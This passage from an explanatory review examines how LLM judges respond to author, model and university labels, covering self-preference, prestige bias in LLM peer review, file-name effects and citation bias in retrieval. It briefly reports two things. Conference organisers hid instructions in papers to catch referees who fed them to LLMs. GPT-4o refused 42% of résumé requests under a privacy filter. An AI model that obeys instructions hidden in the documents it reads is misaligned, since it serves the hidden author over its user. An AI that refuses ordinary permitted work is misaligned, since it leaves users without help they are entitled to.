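Gemini chose its own posts least often when they carried its own name, and more than four times as often when they carried Claude's. Labelling ChatGPT's posts with its own name made it slightly less likely to choose them. If judges favoured their own names, each row would be highest under the name of the model that wrote the posts. Only Claude favoured its own name, and that doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because the other judges favoured Claude's name too.

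Self-preference can also explain little of Claude's preference for its own labelled posts. When Saraf and colleagues added true labels, Claude chose its own posts 13.3 points more often, and ChatGPT, which had not written them, chose them 11 points more often. Part of both increases came from the judges choosing posts labelled "Gemini" less often, since they then had to choose something else. Claude's name apparently made all three judges more likely to choose a post, while Gemini's name made them less likely to.

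These results come from ten titles, so a judge changing its choice for one title moves the share by 10 points, and the largest shift is equivalent to five titles. Saraf and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The drop for posts labelled "Gemini" is probably real because it is large and appears with all three judges, but a difference of 5 or 10 points could easily disappear with other titles. The names' associations will also have changed since 2025, so these results do not show which company's name would help a text today.

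### A larger test with medical answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested newer models on more material. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered doctors' questions and then ranked all eight answers to each one. For 200 of the questions, they ranked the answers once without names and once with the true names. Ansari and colleagues measured self-preference as

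*bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the judge that wrote the answer*

If the other judges put an answer in fourth place on average and its author puts it third, the bias is one place. The average bias was 1.24 places without names and 1.15 with them. The reduction of 0.09 places was statistically significant, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.15, but removed only about 8% of the bias. Seven of the eight judges showed a reduction, though only Claude Opus 5's was significant after correction for multiple tests.

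This measure suits the question because it cancels out a reputation that all judges share. Suppose Claude's name moves an answer up one place in every ranking. The other judges' average and Claude's own ranking then both change by one place, and the bias stays the same. It would increase only if the name moved the answer up further in Claude's ranking than in the others'. Ansari and colleagues found no such difference for any of the eight judges, so seeing their own names did not make them noticeably more partial to their own answers. Because shared effects cancel out, the result can't show how much the names changed the rankings overall. The test also included no false labels, so it can't separate the effect of a name from that of the answer it belongs to.

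A judge can favor its own name only if it can identify that name, and many models can't unless someone tells them. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, and both answered Claude 2.0. The question was leading, but a model that could reliably identify itself would have corrected it.

### Judges told that they are another model

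Lehr and colleagues found the problem by accident. They gave models eight pleasant words, such as "love" and "peace", and eight unpleasant ones, and asked them to write one of two model names after each. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o paired nearly all the pleasant words with GPT and the unpleasant ones with its rival. When the researchers used the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API), the preference disappeared.

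On the ChatGPT website, a hidden instruction called a system prompt identifies the model as ChatGPT. A direct call has no such line unless the developer adds one, so Lehr and colleagues added it themselves, sometimes with the wrong name. The table shows the percentage of words that GPT-4o assigned in GPT's favour (pleasant words to GPT or unpleasant ones to the rival). An even split would be 50%.

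| Identity given to GPT-4o | GPT against Gemini | GPT against Claude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| ChatGPT | 94.3 | 91.2 |
| The rival in that comparison | 0.2 | 0.4 |

One sentence in the system prompt reversed the preference almost completely. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed its assigned identity less closely. It assigned 98.9% of the words in Gemini's favour against GPT when the prompt called it Gemini, and 55.6% when the prompt called it ChatGPT. Models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families also favoured their own names when told who they were, and false identities weakened or reversed the preference.

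Reputation can't explain this reversal, because GPT's and Gemini's reputations were the same throughout. Lehr and colleagues also used a made-up model name, Kingo, which had no reputation, and models told that they were Kingo favoured it. Merely mentioning a name doesn't explain the preference either, because the instruction "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference for GPT and often strengthened the preference for the rival.

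Role-play is the harder alternative to rule out. A model told that it is Gemini may write what it expects Gemini to write, including praise for Gemini. Lehr and colleagues tested this by also telling the models to be neutral and unbiased, which barely reduced the preference. They conclude that the models were not just playing a role. However, a model could follow both instructions by playing a Gemini that claims to be neutral but still favours itself. Anyone relying on the judge's scores faces the same bias whether or not the model is role-playing.

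Word lists are very different from grading, so Lehr and colleagues also had models rate things connected to the models themselves. One test described a job applicant who praised one model and dismissed another. The other two described security software and a medical chatbot that each ran on one model instead of its rival. Each model rated these on seven-point scales after a system prompt gave it either its true identity or the rival's. In 20 of the 24 comparisons, the ratings significantly favoured the option linked to the assigned identity. Most of the differences were less than a quarter of a point.

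The medical chatbot shows how reputation and identity can work together. Write *R* for a judge's general preference for its real model over the rival, whatever it believes about itself, and *I* for the extra points that go to whichever model it believes it is. The gap between the two ratings should then be *R + I* under the true identity and *R − I* under the false one. The average of the two gaps gives *R*, and half the difference between them gives *I*. These are the gaps in the safety ratings:

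| Judge and rival | Gap under true identity | Gap under false identity | *R* | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with Gemini as rival | +0.15 | −0.55 | −0.20 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with Claude as rival | −0.14 | −0.38 | −0.26 | 0.12 |

GPT-4o generally rated the Gemini-powered chatbot as safer, but it favoured the ChatGPT-powered one when it believed that it was ChatGPT. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the Claude-powered chatbot as safer even when it knew that it was Gemini, which is similar to how Gemini 2.5 Flash treated blog posts with Claude's name. The calculation shows that both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave extra points to the model they believed they were. An experiment that used only their true identities would have made GPT-4o look biased towards itself and Gemini biased against itself.

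Lehr and colleagues did not have their models grade texts, and the two models they tested most are from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to current graders. Still, a judge could treat texts labelled with a model's name differently depending on whether its system prompt says which model it is. Researchers usually test judges through an API, often without that line, while a company building a grading product may well begin its instructions with it. A label-swap test run without the line could therefore miss a preference for the judge's own name that appears in the product.

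## Research papers with the author's university changed

A university's name carries a reputation, as a model's name does, and referees of scientific papers often see it. Single-blind review hides only the referee's name, while double-blind review also hides the authors' names. Three large audits had LLMs referee the same papers with different universities listed and found that a famous university raises the score, usually by a few percent of the scale at most. The evidence that it changes accept-or-reject decisions is weaker, and the audited models are all from 2025 or earlier.

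### Famous and unknown human authors

*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which Huber and colleagues sent 3,300 potential human reviewers a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known early-career researcher. When the paper carried no name, 48.2% of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 22.6% when they saw the laureate's name and 65.4% when they saw the unknown author's. The experiment used only one paper, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues doubt that the effect would be as large in real editorial decisions, where more is at stake.

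Similar evidence comes from a working journal. Rebecca Blank's randomised trial at the *American Economic Review*, published in 1991, compared single-blind with double-blind review. Howell and colleagues cite it as showing that double-blind review lowered acceptance rates for authors from highly ranked institutions. Results on gender are more mixed, and they also cite an analysis of 145 journals that found no systematic disadvantage for women.

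Outside such experiments, prestige is hard to separate from quality. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a 1994 study in which papers by authors with ties to a journal's editors were more likely to be accepted, but were also cited more often after publication. With an LLM, an experimenter can submit the same paper repeatedly and change only the author's university.

### Sixteen universities on the same papers

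In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) sampled 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They took 12 from each of 21 subfields, half of them accepted and half rejected. Each prompt contained the full paper with one invented author at one of 16 universities. Eight were highly ranked universities, such as MIT and Cambridge, and eight were lower-ranked ones, such as the University of Rostock and the University of Lagos. Nine models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, each wrote a short review of the paper and then rated it from 1 to 10.

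Every paper had 16 versions attributed to stronger universities and 16 to weaker ones, with a male and a female author name for each university. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared each version in one group with each version in the other, making 256 comparisons per paper. The table shows how often each group received the higher rating, for accepted papers and six of the models.

| Model | Hard rating: stronger / weaker / tie (%) | Soft rating: stronger / weaker / tie (%) |
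|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 / 1.5 / 94.2 | 68.6 / 26.6 / 4.8 |
| Mistral Small | 14.0 / 5.5 / 80.5 | 65.3 / 29.8 / 4.9 |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7 / 9.8 / 67.5 | 49.8 / 29.6 / 20.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 / 1.1 / 97.2 | 56.8 / 27.7 / 15.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 / 6.2 / 78.5 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 / 7.4 / 67.4 | – |

All nine models favoured the stronger universities on both accepted and rejected papers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also ran a significance test for each model, apparently leaving out papers on which the two groups tied. Across the models, the stronger group did better on 64.5% to 94.2% of the remaining papers. The largest of the nine *p*-values was 0.0013, so all nine results would remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

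### What a soft rating adds

A hard rating is the single score that a model outputs, and a soft rating is the average of its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Macharla Vasu and colleagues rounded the soft ratings to two decimal places. They report no soft ratings for GPT-4o mini and Gemini, which they could use only through the companies' APIs.

Suppose a model reads a paper labelled Savannah State University and puts 55% of the probability on a 6 and 45% on a 5. With an MIT label, it puts 60% on the 6 and 40% on the 5. The hard rating is 6 both times, so the comparison is a tie. The soft ratings are

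*0.55 × 6 + 0.45 × 5 = 5.55*

*0.60 × 6 + 0.40 × 5 = 5.60*

and MIT wins by 0.05 points. A win by 0.01 points or by 3 points would have counted exactly the same.

Ministral's soft win rate of 68.6% measures how often the stronger universities come out ahead, not by how much. If every untied comparison differed by 0.05 points, the average advantage would be 0.05 × (0.686 − 0.266), or 0.02 points on a ten-point scale. If each differed by half a point, the average advantage would be 0.21 points, but the win rate would still be 68.6%. Ministral's hard ratings tied in 94.2% of comparisons, which suggests that most of the differences were small.

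Macharla Vasu and colleagues interpret the jump from 4.3% to 68.6% as a hidden bias, and suggest that training on human preferences makes a model's output look neutral while its internal scoring remains skewed. Rounding would produce the same jump without any training to hide the bias, because two versions of a paper with slightly different soft ratings can receive the same hard rating. With ties removed, the soft ratings are not clearly more biased than the hard ones. Ministral's hard ratings favour the stronger university in 74% of untied comparisons and its soft ratings in 72%. For QwQ, the shares are 70% and 63%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share is higher in the soft ratings, at 67% compared with 61%. Testing the training explanation would require soft ratings from the same model before and after training on human preferences.

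Hard ratings give a better idea of the effect's size. In the reviews that Macharla Vasu and colleagues quote, the two ratings usually differ by one point. If they differed by one point in every untied comparison, Gemini would rate accepted papers about 0.18 points out of 10 higher on average when they were attributed to the stronger university, and Ministral would rate them 0.03 points higher.

### University, country and name

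Changing the university often changed the country and the author's name too. The author at MIT was named Liam Smith or Olivia Johnson, and the author at Midlands State University in Zimbabwe was named Tatenda Moyo or Tariro Ndlovu. Four of the eight weaker universities were in Vietnam, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Nigeria, which had no university in the stronger group. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier audits had not varied prestige and country independently.

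The results for individual universities help distinguish between these explanations. The table shows, for each university, how often Gemini gave a paper a higher hard rating with that affiliation than with one from the opposite group.

| Country | Stronger universities | Weaker universities |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Carnegie Mellon 27.0%, MIT 25.9% | Texas A&M–Kingsville 8.6%, Savannah State 6.2% |
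| Germany | Max Planck Institute 27.7%, TU Munich 26.4% | Rostock 11.4% |
| China | Peking 25.7%, Tsinghua 24.0% | Henan 8.0% |
| Only in one group | ETH Zurich 26.8%, Cambridge 25.1% | Dong A 8.1%, Lagos 6.2%, Gondar 5.9%, Midlands State 5.7% |

The authors at Savannah State had the same names as those at MIT, but Gemini preferred their papers about as rarely as those from Lagos. Savannah State also ranked last with five of the other models. Country may matter a little, since Rostock did best among the weaker universities with Gemini and several other models, but most of the gap is between universities in the same country.

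### Other facts about the author

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also varied gender, seniority and publication record, one at a time. The gender results had no consistent direction. With authors at the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, Mistral Small's hard ratings of accepted papers favoured women in 10.1% of comparisons and men in 5.1%. Gemini's ratings of rejected papers favoured men in 19.0% of comparisons and women in 13.3%.

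Changing the author's credentials had a larger effect than changing the university. Most models rated the same paper higher when its author was a senior principal investigator than when the author was an undergraduate. Several models, including GPT-4o mini, did this for more than a quarter of accepted papers and rarely did the reverse. Publication records had an even larger effect. GPT-4o mini, QwQ and Mistral Small rated more than 40% of accepted papers higher when the author had 100 publications at leading venues than when the author had none. These contrasts are more extreme than the difference between two universities, so the percentages don't show which kind of information has more influence in ordinary use.

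### From ratings to acceptance

A small change in a rating matters most when the paper is close to the pass mark. For four models, Macharla Vasu and colleagues set a pass mark from the ratings without an author line and counted how many decisions changed when they added one. Here are the percentages of papers that changed with a stronger university and with a weaker one:

| Model | Accepted papers now rejected: stronger / weaker | Rejected papers now accepted: stronger / weaker |
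|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 19.0 / 23.0 | 7.1 / 4.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 17.5 / 23.8 | 6.3 / 3.2 |
| QwQ 32B | 3.2 / 7.9 | 21.4 / 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10.3 / 17.5 | 16.7 / 10.3 |

Much of this change is unrelated to prestige. The first DeepSeek model turned 19% of acceptances into rejections even when the author came from a stronger university, while QwQ became more lenient with either kind of university. Adding any author line seems to have changed how strict these models were, and there is no way to tell why without a placebo line. The effect of prestige is the difference between the two figures in each cell. With equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, this means a stronger university raises the share of accepted papers by about 3 to 7 percentage points.

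The pass mark makes this estimate uncertain. Macharla Vasu and colleagues wanted to match ICLR's acceptance rate of 31.7%, but they describe the pass mark as the 31.7th percentile of the ratings. If that description is accurate, around two-thirds of papers would pass instead of one-third. The number of borderline papers could be quite different at a stricter mark.

### Harvard, Stanford and two state universities

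Howell and colleagues avoided the problem with countries by pairing universities in the same state. They matched Harvard with Bridgewater State University in Massachusetts, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. They labeled ten papers from *PNAS*, a multidisciplinary science journal, with 40 invented author names from each university. GPT-4o-mini acted as both a specialist reviewer and an editor, who scored each paper and could reject it without review.

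Changing the author's university from a prestigious one to its less prestigious neighbour lowered the editor's score by about 0.8 points out of 100 (1.0% of the average of 82) and the reviewer's by about 0.4 points (0.6% of the average of 72). The reviewer's rejection rate rose by 0.5 percentage points from an average of 6.7%, which was barely significant (*p* = 0.045).

Howell and colleagues also estimated the effects of gender, race and university separately for the physical, biological and social sciences, which produced 65 tests. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual threshold of 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁵, or 96%. Howell and colleagues therefore used the Holm correction, which sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/65, the next with 0.05/64, and so on, stopping at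 the first that isn't below its threshold.

After correction, papers labelled with the less prestigious universities still received lower editor scores in all three fields, by 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in the biological sciences and 1.7% in the social sciences. The reviewer's penalty remained only in the physical sciences. No effect of university on rejection remained in any field.

One result about rejections did remain significant in a separate set of 20 tests. The reviewer rejected women's papers 0.6 percentage points more often than men's at the less prestigious universities, and 1.0 points less often at the prestigious ones. Neither gap is significant on its own after correction, but the 1.6-point difference between them is (corrected *p* = 0.013). The reviewer's scores followed the same pattern. GPT-4o-mini seems to have treated women slightly better or worse than men depending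 on where they worked, and averaging over all universities would hide this.

The editor's rejections could hardly have shown an effect. All of them were among the three biology papers, and the overall rejection rate was almost exactly one in ten under every label, which suggests that the editor rejected the same paper nearly every time and accepted the other nine. The journal had already published all ten papers, so few were borderline. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for ordinary submissions.

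### A named author compared with none

Howell and colleagues' most prominent result is that revealing the author's identity cut the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. This figure is for the reference author in their regression, a white man at a prestigious university. Adding the university effect gives the change from the blind condition for a white man at a less prestigious university.

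| Outcome | Harvard or Stanford, compared with blind | Less prestigious university, compared with blind |
|---|---|---|
| Editor's score | +1.3% | +0.3% |
| Reviewer's score | +1.0% | +0.5% |
| Reviewer's rejection rate | −1.7 points | −1.2 points |

By these estimates, GPT-4o-mini rated papers with a named author and university higher than anonymous ones. The increase was slight for less prestigious universities and larger for Harvard and Stanford. If papers were competing for a limited number of places, authors at Bridgewater State would still do worse when every paper named its author than when none did. As in the ICLR audit, the increase might come from having an author line at all.

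The reduction in rejections is also less certain than it looks. The named conditions produced 80,000 reviewer recommendations, but the blind condition produced only 500. The reviewer rejected 41 of those 500 (8.2%), compared with about 34 expected at the average rate. A difference of seven or eight rejections could be due to chance. Howell and colleagues report a standard error of 0.35 percentage points, but they calculated it by grouping responses by author name, and the blind condition is a single group. Treating the 500 responses as independent gives a standard error of about 1.2 points.

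### Famous economists and their universities

Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 1,220 economics papers, including 120 written by AI models. In a first test, four LLMs that saw neither the author nor the journal gave higher scores to papers from higher-ranked journals. The researchers then swapped the labels on 330 of the papers, three from each of 110 journals. Each paper appeared once without an author, once under each of 20 names and once under each of six universities, making 8,910 versions in total. Half of the names belonged to leading economists and half were invented.

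Each model rated each version on a six-point scale from "definite reject" to "accept as is" for a leading economics journal. The table shows the change in rating from the anonymous version. Pataranutaporn and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests, so this report uses their standard errors to apply the Holm method to all 40 effects of names and universities. Asterisks mark the effects that remain significant after this correction.

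| Label | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading male economists | +0.39* | +0.03 | +0.40* | +0.23* |
| Leading female economists | +0.29* | −0.04 | +0.35* | +0.18* |
| MIT | +0.22* | +0.12 | +0.12* | +0.11* |
| Harvard | +0.24* | +0.08 | +0.12* | +0.18* |
| London School of Economics | +0.15 | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| University of Cape Town | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
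| Nanyang Technological University | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.07 |
| Chulalongkorn University | +0.03 | −0.15* | −0.08 | −0.02 |

GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama mainly gave higher ratings to papers with a famous name attached, and their ratings for less famous universities were close to those for anonymous papers. Claude's ratings hardly changed for famous people. Its bonus for MIT was not statistically significant after correction, but its penalty for Chulalongkorn University in Thailand was. Human referees in the Nobel experiment showed both a large reward and a large penalty, whereas these models mostly showed one or the other.

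GPT-4o mini rated papers from the top 25 journals an average of 0.30 points higher than papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th. A leading male economist's name raised the rating by more than this difference, and an MIT label raised it by about three-quarters of the difference. Both effects are large compared with how much the model's ratings changed with quality, but they are well under one step on the rating scale.

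The rating gap between leading male and female economists is weaker evidence of gender bias than Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest, because the five real men named in the labels may have been more famous than the five real women. Every model gave nearly the same ratings to invented male and female names, which carry no fame. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also write that invented names were indistinguishable from no name, but their table shows small bonuses from GPT-4o mini and a small penalty from Claude for women, none of which is statistically significant after correction.

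The models rarely recommended rejecting a published paper, so the experiment shows little about rejection. Llama's average rating in the first experiment was 5.72 out of 6, so a famous author could raise it only slightly.

### Universities given as reasons

Marioriyad and colleagues found that judges comparing short answers almost never mention the source label. Some LLM reviews of research papers do mention it. QwQ wrote in one review, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." In another, it attributed its high confidence partly to the author being from MIT. Gemini wrote that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints" and rated the paper 6. It rated the same paper 8 when the author was at Peking University.

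Some of QwQ's reviews mention the university and say it should not count. One notes that the author is from Dong A University in Vietnam, which it doesn't recognise as a top institution, "but that shouldn't bias the review". That review rated the paper 6, compared with 7 when the university was listed as MIT. Occasionally, a review with such a disclaimer gave a higher rating than the MIT version received. QwQ rated one paper 8 with Savannah State listed and 7 with MIT, and the Savannah State review asked whether this was the authors' first submission to a leading conference.

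These responses gave the review before the rating, so a remark about the university could have influenced the score. Macharla Vasu and colleagues chose the excerpts to illustrate the problem and don't report how common such remarks are. Gemini mentioned weaker universities in some reviews but never a stronger one, so its reviews could contain signs of a penalty for Lagos but not of a reward for MIT.

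### Authors whom the model recognises

Removing the author line may not hide the author. Human referees often recognise established authors in double-blind review, and they can search for a draft online. GPT-4o-mini had no internet access, but earlier drafts and press coverage in its training data let it identify who wrote six of Howell and colleagues' ten papers.

This casts doubt on the anonymous condition in the economics audit. Pataranutaporn and colleagues chose papers published in late 2024 or early 2025 so that the models would not know who wrote them. But economists usually circulate drafts before publication, as Pataranutaporn and colleagues note when discussing human referees. A model might have recognised some of the anonymous papers and scored them partly on the real author's reputation. It might also have discounted a false name on a paper it knew. The comparison between labels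 would still be fair, because every label went on the same papers, but recognition could make the measured label effect smaller than it would be for unfamiliar work.

Hiding an author from a newer model with web access is harder still, because a search for the title may find a signed draft.

### Audits from 2026

The audits described above used models that were already small or old when the papers appeared. Newer audits either test older models or address a different question.

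Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, reports no effect of the university. The experiment used 165 submissions to ICLR 2026, with the authors hidden, placed at highly ranked universities or placed at invented institutions that sounded small. To prevent recognition, Alharbi also removed the acknowledgements and reference lists, which can reveal an author through self-citation. The average scores out of 10 hardly moved:

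| Model | Authors hidden | Prestigious university | Small institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7.43 | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Pixtral Large | 7.11 | 7.13 | 7.08 |

These reviewers hardly responded to quality either. Human referees gave an average of 3.4 to clearly rejected papers and 6.8 to clearly accepted ones, while both models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 8.1. The models also found only 12.1% of the errors Alharbi had planted in the papers. A reviewer that gives nearly everything a 7 can't show much bias, so the null result is weak evidence that a model that does distinguish good papers from bad ones would be unbiased. Both models are also older than the papers, because Alharbi wanted papers they could not have seen in training.

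*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) tested eight LLMs on recommending papers rather than refereeing them. Changing only information about authority, such as the publication venue or the authors' institution, altered 39.2% of the recommendations, mostly in favor of the more prestigious option. The venue mattered more than the institution. The proprietary frontier models were less susceptible than open models with seven to nine billion parameters, but instructions to ignore authority sometimes backfired with the frontier models. Such instructions also reduced the models' mentions of authority more than its influence on their recommendations. The models had less information about each paper than a referee would, and the study suggests that giving them the full papers might reduce the bias.

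*Same Text, Different Filename* tested much newer models as judges in October 2026, from the GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4 generations, and they still responded to authors' names. But it did not vary the university or use research papers. It cites a 2026 study by Rospocher in which author metadata, including the tier of the institution, affected LLM scores in peer review. Together, these results make it likely that some current models still respond to prestige, but they don't show how much the author's university affects the strongest models' evaluations when they read a whole paper.

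### Rules on AI reviewing and author names

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that most computer-science conferences either forbid referees to use LLMs or allow only limited help. ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with 24,661 submissions, used both policies for its main track. Under the conservative policy, referees could not use an LLM at any stage. Under the permissive one, they could use it to understand a paper and related work or to polish a review, but they could not ask it for strengths and weaknesses, an assessment of quality or a draft review. For 29.4% of the papers, authors insisted on the conservative policy.

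Many referees broke these rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of referees under the conservative policy admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. The organisers also hid instructions in submitted papers to catch referees who gave the papers to an LLM. They caught several hundred reviews this way and rejected the offenders' own submissions. LLM judgements therefore reach referees even at conferences that forbid them, where nobody is likely to check those judgements for bias.

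In a randomised comparison of two ICML review policies, Kim and colleagues found almost the same acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%), although 91.5% of referees reported using an LLM when they were allowed to. This doesn't test bias towards universities, because ICML uses double-blind review and the submissions that referees give to an LLM normally have no author line.

Economics journals are more exposed because most use single-blind review, according to Pataranutaporn and colleagues. *Same Text, Different Filename* reports that leading economics journals adopted an AI tool called Refine in 2026 to check the technical quality of papers before publication. A technical check does not decide whether a paper is accepted, but any AI system given a paper with its title page also receives the authors' names and universities.

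Finance and accounting journals disagree about whether to allow LLM refereeing. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, offer evidence for allowing part of it. GPT-4o refereed papers from two 2024 finance meetings, and those it scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in a top-three finance journal within two years, after allowing for the authors' reputations. Its judgements of correctness and exposition were informative, but its judgements of originality and significance predicted nothing, and the same was true of GPT-5. Lu and colleagues would leave originality and significance to people, which is close to ICML's permissive policy, except that ICML also forbids referees to ask an LLM whether the work is sound.

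A journal can enforce blinding more strictly with an LLM than with a person, because the journal controls everything in the prompt. Howell and colleagues recommend blinding the model instead of instructing it to be fair, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues advise editors to remove all identifying information first. Neither group tested how well removing the author line works when the model can search the web.

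## File names, document metadata and ways to remove labels

A model judging a text can receive an author label that nobody meant to give it, such as the file name "draft_from_ChatGPT" on a student's essay or a byline that a search tool adds to each page it retrieves. Such labels may become more common because EU law now requires AI output to carry a machine-readable mark, as the economist Sergey Popov notes in *Same Text, Different Filename*. Popov tested file names, while another group tested labels on the documents that a model cites in its answers.

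### The same text under eight file names

Popov asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing quality of documents from 0 to 10 and return only the number. In the larger of two experiments, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each wrote one text for each of 30 briefs, on subjects from eigenvalues to coffee. Each of the 90 texts appeared under eight file names. One was plain ("Document"), one ended in "_v2", and the others ended in "_from_" followed by Sergey, Chen, Catherine, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The three judges scored every text 12 times under every name, each time in a new conversation, which produced 25,920 scores.

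| Judge | AI names minus human names (95% interval) | Own name minus rivals' names, on own family's texts | Extra points for own family's texts under the plain name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.11 (−0.13 to −0.10) | +0.02 | +0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.12 (−0.16 to −0.08) | +0.02 | −0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.13 (−0.15 to −0.11) | +0.16 | +0.55 |

The penalty for AI names was only about 1% of the scale, but it appeared in all 30 briefs with Sol and Argon and in 26 with Sonnet. Only Argon gave its own name a noticeable bonus. The last column shows estimated blind self-preference, adjusted for each judge's severity and each writer's quality. For all three judges, it is larger than the effect of the names.

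The smaller experiment used four texts that Popov had written without AI, six of the file names and 152 repetitions. Popov concludes from it that Sonnet preferred AI names to human ones, but that comparison averaged "Sergey" with the plain name. The study's other comparisons make it possible to work out how much each kind of name changed the score relative to the plain one:

| Judge | Sergey | Chen | AI names, on average |
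|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.16 |

Sonnet scored the AI names and "Sergey" equally, so it showed no preference for AI authors here. It scored the plain file name lower, which means a plain name is not a neutral baseline, at least for this judge.

Some effects on single documents were larger than these averages. Argon scored texts labelled "Chen" 0.05 points below the same texts labelled "Sergey" on average, but 0.24 points above on an exam answer and 0.35 below on a book extract. Popov used the 90 texts to estimate how much of the variation caused by labels was the same from one text to the next, and found 64% for Sol, 63% for Argon and 18% for Sonnet. Subtracting an average label effect from Sonnet's scores would therefore leave most of that variation.

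The service Popov used to reach the models strips the names from uploaded files, so Popov typed each name into the prompt. A small check with Claude and the exam answer suggests that this choice affects the scores. With the file name in the prompt, changing it from plain to "Claude" raised the average score from 3.56 to 4.25. When Claude opened an uploaded file instead, the same change lowered the average from 4.77 to 4.49. The check covered only one text and one model, but the main results may not apply unchanged to a system that accepts uploads.

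### Citations in search answers

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system fetches documents and a language model uses them to write an answer with citations. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model is more likely to cite a document when it is labeled as human-written, in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*. Abolghasemi's doctoral thesis, *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems* (2026), gives the full results.

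The researchers took 500 questions from each of two public collections. For each question, GPT-4, Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B received ten documents, only one of which contained the answer. Llama 3 had paraphrased the documents, so each had a human and an AI version. The models answered with no labels, true labels and false labels.

In the version of the test that best isolated the effect of the labels, all ten documents were the human originals and only the labels changed. The table shows the average percentage of a model's citations that went to the correct document in one of the two collections.

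| Model | Right document labelled human, others LLM | Labels exchanged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3 | 44.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.4 | 45.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4 | 69.1 | 65.8 | 3.3 |

All the models cited the right document more accurately when its label said "human", by about 3 to 18 percentage points across the main tests. It was the only document with its label in both arrangements, so standing out can't explain the difference. The labels mainly affected which document the models cited. The share of correct answers changed by at most 2.4 points in the comparisons in the table, and for GPT-4 it was lower with the "human" label. A website could exploit the citation advantage by declaring that a person wrote its pages.

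The prompt told the models that people had written some documents and an LLM had written the others, which makes the distinction more noticeable than an ordinary byline would. When Abolghasemi replaced "human" with invented personal names, the bias remained but was usually smaller. Real search results would also mix the labels among right and wrong documents. All three models are old, so the experiment is better evidence that bylines can affect citations than of how much they do now.

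### What each remedy changes

Most proposed remedies leave the label in the prompt:

| Remedy | Label | Stylistic clues |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or standardising metadata | Removed | Remain |
| Scoring with and without the label | Effect measured | Remain |
| Telling the judge to ignore the source | Remains | Remain |
| Detailed rubric | Remains | Remain |
| Several judges | Remains | Remain |
| Rewriting the text | Remains unless removed separately | Partly removed |

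Removing the label is also the easiest fix. Popov recommends scrambling all metadata before the judge sees a document, but did not test this. The low scores for the plain name are a reason to give every file the same name. If a system deleted only the names it recognised, Sonnet might score those files lower than the ones the system missed.

Even without a label, the judge can still react to the writing itself. When Chae and colleagues used material with no prose style, blind self-preference disappeared under controls, so removing the label may be enough for such material, though it is less likely to be enough for essays. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found demographic bias in LLM hiring decisions even with anonymised résumés, which still contained social and cultural clues, and *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) raises a similar concern about research papers.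 Removing names can also disrupt a judge. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) excluded GPT-4o from a comparison of résumés with and without a privacy filter because the model refused 42% of requests.

Scoring each item with and without its label measures how much the label changes the score, but it removes the label's effect only if the system uses the unlabeled score. A system could instead score every text under the same set of labels and average the results. The real label would then not affect the result, but grading would take several times as many model calls as grading without labels.

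### Telling the judge to ignore the source

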